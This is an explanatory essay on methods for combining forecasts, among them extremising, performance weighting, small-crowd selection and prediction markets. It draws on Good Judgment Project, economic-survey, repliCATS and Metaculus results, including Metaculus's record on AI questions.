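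Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, also note that the best transformation for unanimous forecasters may be none. They used an exponent of 3 to 4 in the first season. By the fourth season, the fitted values were 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters. The later values come from a different crowd and a different set of weights, but the theory predicts a fall when team members share information.

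A question from 2011 shows how extremising can make a forecast worse. The project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. Its best forecasters began near 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A steady forecast of 15% would have scored 1.44. Extremising that forecast by the factor of 1.5 gives 7%, which would have scored 1.73.

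A base rate that all the forecasters use is shared evidence too, and this matters most for rare events. Suppose an event has a base rate of 1%, and forecasters with separate pieces of bad news have all raised their estimates to 2%. Pooling their evidence ought to give more than 2%. The usual formula, with a factor of 1.73, instead moves the estimate further from 50%, to 0.12%, far below the base rate. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively suggests extremising the distance from the historical base rate in log-odds, which gives 3.3%. The two results differ by a factor of almost 30, so anyone extremising estimates of AI risk would first have to settle on a base rate.

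### What held up in later seasons

Ungar and colleagues compared the parts of the aggregation rule on first-season questions. Extremising helped most, followed by discounting old forecasts, and weighting people by their test scores helped least. The median was a close second to the extremised average. But analysis of the project's own forecasts guided the settings, so the results are weak evidence of how the rule would perform on new questions.

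The fourth season gives a better test of the rule, because the project had fitted it to the first three seasons. Atanasov and colleagues report the following Brier scores for the 136 new questions. The ordinary teams had 430 members and the superforecaster teams had 139. The markets, discussed below, had separate traders.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
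| Teams, full rule | 0.203 | 0.156 |
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |

The full rule cut the error by 11% for ordinary teams and by 6% for superforecasters. This comparison tests the whole rule, so it can't show how much of the gain came from recency and how much from the weights. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities made almost no difference, with a score of 0.157 for the superforecaster teams.

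Extremising did get a separate test on market prices. The factor that had worked best on prices in the third season, 1.32, reduced the error of the superforecasters' market in the fourth from 0.173 to 0.161. The best factor in hindsight, 1.75, would have reduced it only slightly further, to 0.158. The standard deviation of scores across questions rose from 0.242 to 0.273, as would be expected if extremising improved many forecasts slightly and made the bad misses worse.

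These gains are much smaller than some summaries suggest. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winning algorithm beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. But the algorithm combined forecasts from people outside the control group, so that figure reflects both better forecasters and a better aggregation rule.

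In the fourth season, the choice of forecasters mattered more than the aggregation rule. A simple average of the superforecasters beat the full rule applied to ordinary teams, 0.166 to 0.203. Averaging only two of the ten superforecaster teams, about 26 people, still beat it with a score of around 0.176. The superforecasters and the ordinary teams were about equally well calibrated, but the superforecasters were better at separating likelier events from less likely ones. Extremising can't supply the knowledge needed to do this, though it can correct calibration.

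Picking superforecasters is an extreme form of performance weighting that gives everyone else a weight of zero. The weights can't explain the whole gain, because the superforecasters also worked together and put in far more effort. Giving the same people all the weight within an ordinary crowd might have produced a smaller gain.

Other comparisons also favour methods more complex than a simple average. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner et al. (2014) found that correcting individual forecasts and then averaging them in log-odds improved the Brier score by 26.7%. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues separated forecasting errors into bias, noise and missing information. They found that simple averaging of geopolitical forecasts worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods also reduced bias and extracted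 more information.

### Polls against prediction markets

In the project's prediction markets, people used play money to buy and sell contracts that paid $100 if an event happened and nothing otherwise. A price of $30 stood for a probability of 30%. Traders determined how much weight their own judgments got, because those who were confident could bet more and move the price further.

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared prediction markets with prediction polls, which ask people for their forecasts directly. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to markets or polls and compared accuracy on 261 events from two seasons. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Team polls beat the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result.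 The team polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

Those markets were continuous double auctions, in which a trader can buy only if another trader is willing to sell. In the third season the project also ran a market with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula after each trade. With the project's settings, buying 100 shares raised the price of a new contract from $50 to $59.87. The project assigned traders to the two markets at random, and on 147 questions the automated market had a Brier score of 0.211 and the auction 0.245. The auction did worst when a question had few traders or had recently opened.

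The fourth-season markets in the table used the automated design. The polls led them by an average of 0.015, with a standard error of 0.010, which is close to a tie. The type of market therefore partly explains the polls' earlier win. The superforecaster comparison is less controlled than the others, because many superforecasters chose for themselves between polls and markets.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining stated probabilities with market prices was significantly more accurate than using market prices alone. The traders evidently had information that the prices did not fully reflect.

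### How stable individual skill is

After the first season, the project put its 60 top performers, the best 2%, into five teams and called them superforecasters. They beat every other group in the second season by a wide margin, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if their earlier success had been luck. In the first week of a question, superforecasters scored 0.25 and trained ordinary teams scored 0.40, where lower is better. In the last week, the scores were 0.07 and 0.16. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the superforecasters' accuracy held up for two years in a row.

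Some of the superforecasters' success came from effort. They made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for members of regular teams, and answered 95 questions on average instead of 61. They also helped each other. The group's results were more stable than its membership. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

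Atanasov and colleagues correlated everybody else's rankings in one season with their rankings in the next. The correlation was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's ranking. A correlation of 0.38 means that someone at the 90th percentile one season would, on average, be at about the 65th the next. Skill is probably somewhat more stable than these correlations suggest, because the calculation left out people who had become superforecasters.

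Forecasters' traits also predict accuracy. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. Better forecasters knew more about politics, scored higher on intelligence tests and were more willing to consider evidence against their views. Of the participants' behaviors during the tournament, updating forecasts frequently was the best single predictor of accuracy.

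In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) compared forecasters' traits with their past scores as predictors of accuracy over two seasons of another geopolitical tournament. Intelligence predicted accuracy consistently. Traits were most useful when a forecaster had few resolved questions, and past scores became the stronger predictor as more questions resolved. Their measure of skill accounted for when people made their forecasts, since forecasting gets easier as the resolution date approaches.

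Picking superforecasters takes 100 or more questions that resolve within months, so, as Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) point out, a tournament on questions that take years to resolve can't use this method. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a one-hour test as a shortcut. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper led by Mark Himmelstein, reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. This is much higher than the 14% implied by a season-to-season correlation of 0.38, although the two figures measure different things. An archive could record test scores for people whose forecasts have not yet resolved, but a general test may not identify the people who are best at forecasting AI.

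### Why weights should lean towards equality

A forecaster's score reflects both skill and luck, and the most extreme scores usually reflect the most luck. The usual remedy is to move each score towards the group average before turning it into a weight. The size of the adjustment depends on how much skill varies between forecasters and how many questions there are.

In a simple example, forecasters estimate quantities with independent, unbiased errors. Their true mean squared errors average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across forecasters. A forecaster's squared error on a single question has a standard deviation of about 1.4. After 25 questions, luck contributes 1.4²/25 = 0.08 to the variance in forecasters' average scores, and skill contributes 0.2² = 0.04. Skill accounts for a third of the total, so an analyst should expect a forecaster's true gap from the average to be only a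 third of the measured gap.

Suppose that Ann has a measured error of 0.5 and Ben has 1.5. Taken at face value, these call for weights of 75% and 25%. The better estimates of their errors are 0.83 and 1.17, which call for weights of 58% and 42%. The expected squared error of the combined forecast is w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂, where w is a weight and v an estimated error:

| Weights for Ann and Ben | After 25 questions | After 100 questions |
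|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25%, from raw scores | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weights from adjusted scores | 0.49 | 0.44 |

After 25 questions, the raw weights do worse than equal weights, even though Ann is probably the better forecaster. If the same measured scores came from 100 questions, two thirds of the gap would be real. The raw weights would beat equal weights, and the adjusted weights, now 67% and 33%, would do better still.

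An analyst can also weight people by how much they add to the crowd's forecast. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured each judge's performance relative to the group, dropped those who made the group worse and weighted the rest. Their method beat equal weighting for 1,233 judges forecasting almost 200 events. A moderately accurate person whose errors differ from everyone else's can improve the crowd's forecast more than a slightly better forecaster who repeats what the others think.

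The Good Judgment Project's weights look steep by comparison, since its top forecaster got 16 times the median weight. But the project set its weights using over 300 past questions and a fitting method that penalises large adjustments. Its crowd was also large. If 100 people had current forecasts and the other 99 each had the median weight, the top forecaster would have 14% of the total. Cooke's method uses far fewer questions and can still give one expert all the weight.

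## Comparisons of many pooling rules on economic and scientific forecasts

When researchers publish a single successful pooling rule, readers can't tell how many others were tried first. Studies that test many rules on the same forecasts and report all the results make selective reporting harder. Economists have the longest series of such comparisons, because central banks have surveyed professional forecasters for decades and new outcomes arrive every quarter.

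### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1989 Robert Clemen reviewed more than 200 studies of combined forecasts and found that a simple average often beat more elaborate rules. James Stock and Mark Watson later named this the forecast combination puzzle. The result is puzzling because equal weights are one possible choice of weights, so the best possible weights can't do worse.

A case with two forecasters shows how fitted weights can lose anyway. Suppose both make unbiased estimates of the same quantity, with errors e₁ and e₂. If the first gets a weight of w and the second gets 1 − w, the combined error is e₂ + w(e₁ − e₂). Its variance is quadratic in w and has the form

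V(w) = V(w\*) + D × (w − w\*)²,

where w\* is the best weight and D is the variance of e₁ − e₂. Any other weight costs D times its squared distance from w\*. Equal weights therefore cost D × (½ − w\*)², while fitted weights cost, on average, D times the mean squared error of the estimated weight. Fitting pays only if the estimate typically lands closer to w\* than ½ does.

Suppose two forecasters' errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the first forecaster is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, which gives a combined variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the variances exactly would reduce the combined variance by only 0.025. If the errors are normally distributed, an analyst who estimates the variances from n past questions gets a weight with a variance of about 0.23/n. This adds 2.5 × 0.23/n, or about 0.58/n, to the combined variance. With ten questions, the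 addition is about 0.058, more than twice the possible reduction. Fitted weights beat equal weights only after more than 20 questions, or over five years of quarterly forecasts.

Larger panels make the problem worse. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, gives the general formula for the best weights, w = Σ⁻¹1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecasters' errors and 1 is a column of ones. For 50 forecasters, Σ contains 1,275 separate variances and covariances. With fewer than 50 past questions, the matrix estimated from the raw data has no inverse. The review reports that rules that ignored the correlations between forecasters did better than rules that estimated them.

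*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits the estimation-error explanation to Smith and Wallis, who showed that a simple average can be more accurate than estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that economies change, so weights fitted to one period may be wrong for the next.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), which concerns forecasts from statistical models, offers a different explanation. It argues that noise from estimating the models can hide even large differences between weighting rules in the usual significance tests. If so, some of the ties in this literature may reflect weak tests, and a tie with the simple average does not prove that the weights are useless.

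### How the rules did on economic data

In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested a wide range of rules on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. The rules included trimmed means, which drop the highest and lowest forecasts; weights based on past performance; weights fitted by least squares; Bayesian methods that pull fitted weights towards a prior value; and principal components, which reduce many forecasts to a few common patterns. The researchers simulated an out-of-sample test by applying each rule to past data as if in real time.

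Only a few rules beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, though more did for inflation. Genre and colleagues then applied White's reality check, which estimates how far ahead the best of many rules would appear to be if none were truly better than the benchmark. After this correction, they warned against assuming that the improvements would last.

The M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, was a much larger test. Wang and colleagues report that a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. But the second-best method overall combined nine models using fitted weights. It set the weights for each series from 42 statistical features of that series, using a rule learned from the whole dataset. Fitted weights can therefore outperform simple combinations when the analyst has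 tens of thousands of resolved cases to learn from, whereas a quarterly survey of economists adds only four outcomes a year for each indicator.

Wang and colleagues find little agreement on whether the mean or the median is more accurate for quantities. Of the studies they cite, one found no significant difference, one favoured the mean, and two favoured the median.

Gaps in the records also limit which rules analysts can use. Forecasters join and leave surveys, and in the inflation survey studied in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), no forecaster took part in every quarter. Analysts can still take an equal-weight average of whoever responded, but many advanced methods need a fixed panel. If analysts fill in the missing forecasts to use these methods, the comparison becomes harder to interpret, because its result depends partly on how they filled them in.

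Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, propose a rule that can use incomplete records. One version chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ wᵢ²(μᵢ − m)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where μᵢ is a person's current forecast, m is the centre of the crowd, and sᵢ is a starting weight based on past accuracy. The first term reduces the influence of forecasts far from the consensus, and the second keeps weights close to the starting values. Su and colleagues report that their approach beat the simple mean and other benchmarks on Walmart sales and on US economic surveys. They designed the rule themselves, so a test by other researchers would be worth more. They also acknowledge that someone far from the consensus may have valuable private information, and on a question where most of the crowd shares an error the first term would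 penalise the people who avoided it.

### Twenty-one rules for predicting replications

The repliCATS project asked groups of people to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. It was part of a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Participants estimated the probability that a repeat of the study would again produce a statistically significant result in the same direction.

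Each participant first researched a claim alone and gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The participants then saw one another's estimates and reasons, discussed them, and gave a second, private estimate. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* reports that 84% of claims were classified correctly in a validation study. The project later assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months.

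*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a two-day workshop in the Netherlands in July 2019. The 25 participants, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, assessed 25 claims that other teams had already tried to replicate. The paper combines their estimates with 21 rules, including the mean, the median, averaged log-odds, an extremised mean and two Bayesian models. Most of the others were weighted averages. In place of a track record, they based the weights on signs of good judgment, such as narrow ranges, quiz scores, long comments, varied reasons, or a willingness to change one's mind after discussion.

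They also ran 15 of the rules on forecasts from the IARPA tournaments. One set of forecasts came from their own team's groups. The other came from random groups of ten drawn from the Good Judgment Project, whose data could be used with only six of the rules. Hanea and colleagues describe the Brier scores here as running from 0 to 1.

| Forecasts | Questions | Share resolving yes | Average Brier scores, best to worst rule |
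|---|---|---|---|
| repliCATS workshop | 25 | 52% | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Tournament groups, own team | 155 | 19% | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Good Judgment Project | 304 | 26% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

The extremised mean ranked at or near the top on at least three of the four performance measures in each dataset. The simple mean was among the worst on at least two, and the median on at least one. Four of the five rules with the best Brier scores on the workshop data used the width of people's ranges. Rules that rewarded varied reasons did relatively badly on the Brier score.

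None of the differences was statistically significant. The rankings also depended on the measure. The rule that rewarded changes of mind ranked first at separating true claims from false ones but was among the worst on every other measure.

The extremised mean had a further advantage because Hanea and colleagues tuned its one parameter on the same outcomes used to score it. The setting for the workshop data was severe, turning an average of 60% into 77% and an average of 10% into 0.01%. A correction this strong can do well when the average forecast is nearly always on the right side of 50%, as it was for more than 84% of the questions in these datasets.

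A rule that combined several features of people's ranges had a fairer test, because its designers had developed it on their own tournament data rather than on the workshop claims. It had one of the better Brier scores on those claims but was among the worst at separating true claims from false ones. Hanea and colleagues conclude that the case for collecting extra information such as quiz scores remains unproven.

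### Averaging a few good forecasters

An analyst can also use past accuracy to choose a small group and weight its members equally. Picking just one person is risky. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of about 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for GDP growth and 32nd for inflation.

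Their alternative is to rank people on earlier questions and average the top three to six. This requires identifying only some of the better forecasters, and averaging even a few people cancels many individual errors. Mannes and colleagues tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. On later questions, the small groups consistently beat the top-ranked person and did at least as well as the whole panel. In the version published in 2014, they covered 90 datasets and recommended averaging the top five people.

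In *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, Olsson and Loveday (2015) compared ten ways of choosing a small group from a larger panel. Their 30 trials covered growth, inflation and unemployment in the US and the euro area, over different periods and forecast horizons. The table shows the squared error of some of the selected groups as a share of the whole panel's error.

| How the group was chosen | Average error ratio | Trials where it beat the whole panel |
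|---|---|---|
| Start with everyone, repeatedly remove the person whose removal helps most | 0.74 | 90% |
| Rank on the past four quarters | 0.84 | 87% |
| Keep everyone who improved the panel, equal weights | 0.89 | 90% |
| Same people, weighted by how much they improved it | 0.96 | 87% |
| Rank on the whole available history | 1.01 | 73% |

Equal weights within the chosen group did better than unequal ones, as the two-forecaster calculation suggests for short histories. But the top method's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Olsson and Loveday trained most methods on only the previous quarter after seeing that this gave the best results. The 30 trials also overlap, because the same economists made many of the forecasts during the same economic shocks.

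### Weighting people by what they add

The third and fourth rows of the table use the contribution method of Budescu and Chen. For each event, they score the crowd's average forecast with and without each person, and the difference is that person's contribution. On their scale, a perfect forecast scores 100 and a forecast of 50% always scores 75. Suppose three people give an event 60%, 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their average, 70%, scores 91. Without the third person, the average would be 60% and score 84, so that person's contribution for this event is +7. Each of the others has a contribution of −2.75. The method drops everyone whose average contribution across events is negative and weights the rest in proportion to their average contributions.

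Budescu and Chen first tested contribution weights on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten. They left out one event at a time and predicted it with weights calculated from the others. The simple average scored 83.7 and the contribution weights scored 88.3, closing 28% of the gap to a perfect score of 100. Weighting all positive contributors equally closed 17%. Weights based on people's own past scores did worse than the simple average, at 77.4.

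One likely reason is that the volunteers chose their own questions, so a high score could mean that someone had picked easy ones, whereas a contribution score compares people with the crowd on the same questions. The advantage was smaller under a logarithmic score, at 7%, so it may matter less to an analyst worried mainly about confident errors.

Budescu and Chen then predicted 90 later events in order, updating the weights after each one resolved. Contribution weights beat the simple average on 71 of them. They report a 39% improvement, but applying the formula from their first test to their average scores of 83.56 and 87.90 gives 26%. On the 16 economic questions, contribution weights did worse than the simple average.

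In a second study, on the European Central Bank's survey, the method raised the score for inflation from 57.9 to 61.0. It barely helped for GDP growth, where both it and the simple average scored below 57.2, the score for treating all seven possible ranges as equally likely. Weighting can't add knowledge that the panel lacks. Only 27% of the forecasters contributed positively on both inflation and growth, while 41% did so on just one. If skill transfers this poorly between two measures of the same economy, a record on one kind of question is a doubtful basis for weights on another.

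For inflation, an equal-weight average of the top six contributors did best, with a score of 62.6. However, Budescu and Chen chose six by trying every group size on the outcomes themselves.

### Twenty rules on a few dozen questions

The risk in choosing the best rule this way grows with the number of rules compared. Suppose that 20 rules are as accurate as the simple average in the long run, and that on any one question the gap between a rule's Brier score and the average's has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 25 questions, each rule's mean gap has a standard error of 0.02. If the gaps are independent, the best of the 20 rules will appear to lead by 0.037 on average, which is almost the whole spread that Hanea and colleagues found on the workshop claims. The chance that at least one rule passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

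Real rules use the same forecasts and tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers both figures. But each extremising factor or group size an analyst tries counts as another rule, and published papers seldom list them all.

A final test set removes this bias by the same logic as nested cross-validation. The analyst reserves some questions before comparing any rules, then uses them once to score only the chosen rule and the simple average. A rule that won by luck has an expected lead of zero on the reserved questions, and its chance of passing the test falls back to 5%. This no longer holds if someone adjusts the rule after seeing the result and scores it on the same questions again.

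The reserved set also has to be large. With the same standard deviation of 0.1, an analyst needs about 50 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.04, and nearly 800 for a lead of 0.01. A study with 25 claims is too small to reserve any. The analyst can instead use questions that have not yet resolved, provided the rule is fixed in advance. The repliCATS team kept the workshop's extremising setting for later claims with unknown outcomes, so replications of those claims could provide the out-of-sample test that the workshop data could not.

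## Questions about AI on Metaculus and other public platforms

For years, the public forecasting website Metaculus combined forecasts on open questions, including some about AI, using both a simple rule and a complex one. It calculated both results before anyone knew the outcomes, so comparing them is an out-of-sample test.

### How Metaculus keeps its record

Forecasters on Metaculus give a probability for each yes-or-no question. For a continuous question, such as a benchmark score or the date of an event, they give a probability distribution over a range. Metaculus says it specifies questions carefully so that everyone understands which outcomes count, both beforehand and afterwards.

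Once the outcome is known, Metaculus resolves the question by recording the answer. A resolution council settles contested cases, according to Longterm Wiki. If a question turns out to be badly worded or to rest on a false assumption, Metaculus can annul it. Nobody gets a score for an annulled question, which is fair to the forecasters but removes the question from the track record.

The Community Prediction, the simpler of the two combined forecasts, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and takes no account of forecasters' past accuracy. Suppose five people forecast 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%, in that order, and the rule gives them weights of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The ordinary median is 30%, but the weighted median is 50%, because the running total of the weights passes 5, half their sum, at the 50% forecast.

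The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to forecasters who have been more accurate in the past, then extremises the result. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes the algorithm as proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun it or measure the effects of weighting and extremising separately. Metaculus kept refining it after June 2017, so its record combines the results of several versions. As of October 2024, Metaculus still provided both forecasts through its API, with the Community Prediction renamed "recency_weighted".

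### The two rules on AI questions

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, May 2023) covers 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, and 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people. Topics included AI capabilities, company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Each score is an average over the time a question was open, and lower scores are better.

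| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Continuous questions (ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score is

∫ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most x, and the second term is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1. If a forecaster put all the probability on a single value, the score would be the distance between that value and the truth. A score of 0.096 is therefore as good as a point forecast that misses by 9.6% of the range.

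The baseline for continuous questions spreads the probability evenly over the range. If the true answers were also spread evenly, it would score 0.167 on average, close to the actual 0.172.

Metaculus concluded that forecasters did better on continuous questions than on yes-or-no questions. The Community Prediction's error was 44% below the baseline on continuous questions, compared with 17% on yes-or-no questions. But the continuous score depends partly on the range the question writer chose. The continuous baseline spreads probability evenly across that range, so it is easy to beat when the range is very wide and includes many values that almost any forecaster could rule out.

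The complex rule scored better on yes-or-no questions, and the simple rule, the Community Prediction, scored slightly better on continuous ones. In the discussion below the analysis, a reader noted that the log score seemed to reverse the result for continuous questions. Metaculus staff replied that higher log scores are better on their site, so the Community Prediction had also done better on that measure, by 0.969 to 0.842. They called the two rules roughly equal on the ranked probability score.

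The staff traced the Community Prediction's larger lead on the log score to overconfidence. On the continuous AI questions with the worst scores, the crowd's ranges were already too narrow, and extremising made them narrower still. The log score penalises excessive narrowness much more than the ranked probability score does. Suppose an analyst narrows a bell-shaped forecast by 18%, and the truth lies three of the original standard deviations from the centre. The ranked probability score gets only 4% worse, but the log score falls by 1.99. If the truth had been at the centre, narrowing would have raised the log score by only 0.20.

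Critics had described the Metaculus community's record on yes-or-no AI questions as near chance, citing a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of them. Metaculus responded by analyzing the full set, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207. In a simulation, the Community Prediction would have scored worse than that almost a quarter of the time even if it had been perfectly calibrated. The simulation treated the questions as independent, so luck could have moved the score by even more if a few developments in AI decided many of them.

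The score does beat that of a simple method, which forecasts each question from the share of earlier questions in its categories that had resolved yes. That method gets a Brier score of 0.248 on AI questions, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

### AI questions compared with all questions

In spring 2023 Metaculus's public track-record page gave the following Brier scores for yes-or-no questions, again averaged over the time each question was open.

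| Questions | Number resolved | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All subjects | 1,735 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

Both rules did worse on AI questions than on questions in general. The complex rule's lead was 0.050 on AI questions but only 0.005 overall, so either performance weighting helps far more on AI questions than on others, or the small number of AI questions makes its benefit look larger than it is.

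The size of the lead on AI is uncertain, because the May analysis gives 0.025 rather than 0.050. If the gap between two rules' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 from question to question, as in the earlier example of 20 rules, an analyst would need about 30 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.050, and about 125 for a lead of 0.025. The 64 questions would therefore be enough to detect the larger lead but too few to detect the smaller one reliably.

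Metaculus also published "postdictions", the forecasts its current algorithm would have made if it had been available when each question closed. In March 2023, the postdictions for the site's artificial intelligence category had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.168 for the algorithm's live forecasts and 0.237 for the Community Prediction. The algorithm's lead over the Community Prediction was therefore about a third larger in this backtest than in live use.

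All these questions had resolved by mid-2023. They can't show how either rule has coped with the much faster progress in AI since then.

### How the early AI forecasts went wrong

An earlier set of 259 Metaculus questions about AI, most of them still open at the time, gives a better idea of the errors behind these scores. It includes 41 resolved questions that asked whether a development would occur by a given date. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the community's probabilities implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent and the probabilities correct, there would be a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer. But a general slowdown in AI could have affected many of the questions at once, so this is weaker evidence that forecasters expected too much progress than the 2.5% figure suggests.

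The same forecasts had about the right level of confidence overall. Their Brier score was 0.2027, and the expected score for perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same probabilities was 0.2032. Extremising them would therefore have helped very little. If the larger set of 64 questions was similar, the complex rule's advantage there came mostly from its weights.

Forecasts of quantities had a different problem, which was overconfidence. On 16 resolved questions with clear implications for the speed or safety of AI progress, the true answer fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution only twice, compared with about eight times expected from well-calibrated forecasts. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, a result that poor would have about a 0.2% chance. The errors didn't lean in either direction, as eight answers implied faster or less safe progress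 than forecast and eight implied the opposite. The two answers inside the middle half were both counts of papers published on a topic.

Some of the surprises had little to do with AI research. Bitcoin mining pushed up the price of graphics chips and made one forecast very inaccurate. On some benchmarks, performance stalled, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it.

### A million questions on four platforms

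In October 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a much larger study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University. They analysed 1,014,122 forecasts on resolved questions from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The data covered ten years and 12 subject areas, with forecast horizons ranging from a few hours to several years.

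Overall, events that the platforms put at a given probability happened about that often. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggests that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The abstract of the published version is more cautious and mentions systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". Tabarrok (2026) quotes that abstract in full in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

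The platforms overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated them for elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). The technology result is in the same direction as the result for the 41 early AI questions, though technology covers much more than AI.

Extremising is the wrong correction for this kind of error. Suppose technology events that a platform puts at 20% happen 15% of the time. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.25 corrects that forecast but raises a 60% forecast to 62%. If the platform overestimates everything by the same amount in log-odds, the 60% forecast should instead fall to about 51%. Giving more weight to the best forecasters would help only if they shared less of the bias.

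*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes an incentive that could contribute to overestimation on Metaculus. A question about whether an AI system will pass some test by 2030 can resolve yes early but can't resolve no until 2030. Someone who prefers to earn points sooner therefore has a reason to report a higher probability than they believe. The log score rewards honest reporting only when the timing of the reward doesn't depend on the answer. Here, a person who believes the probability is q, and values later points at a fraction d of immediate ones, does best to report q/(q + d(1 − q)). With q at 20% and d at 0.8, that is about 24%.

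Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that a market can be well calibrated and still provide no information. The newspaper account partly answers this objection for the four platforms. Their forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, and later forecasts improved mainly at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. In Decker's own comparison of Brier scores, prediction markets also consistently beat every alternative except sports betting.

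Neither result shows which pooling rule is best. The platforms differ in their participants and questions as well as in how they combine forecasts, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the rule.

### Which questions enter the record

People write questions for these platforms about things that interest them and that they expect to be able to resolve, and markets favour subjects that attract traders, so the questions are not a random sample. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* reports that sports account for about 90% of trading volume on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for more than 80% on Polymarket. Good calibration across all of a platform's questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on its AI questions.

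*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that calibration also varies within a platform, depending on the subject and the time left until resolution. There can be less evidence than the number of contracts suggests. In Polymarket's political markets, a link between trade size and calibration was no longer statistically significant once the analysis grouped together trades from the same market.

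Brier scores depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a score of 0.025 for prices 24 hours before resolution, when many answers are nearly obvious. Hypermind, a smaller prediction market, seems to choose harder questions. Hypermind (2026) reports that always forecasting the status quo would have done worse than chance on its yes-or-no questions. Differences between either platform's score and the 0.207 on Metaculus's AI questions would reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the skill of the forecasters.

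Some questions also go unscored. The Polymarket analysis leaves out markets that the platform voided or removed, which will make calibration look better than it was if those markets were less well calibrated than the rest. Other questions stay unresolved. The person who wrote many of Metaculus's early AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but had still not done so 18 months later.

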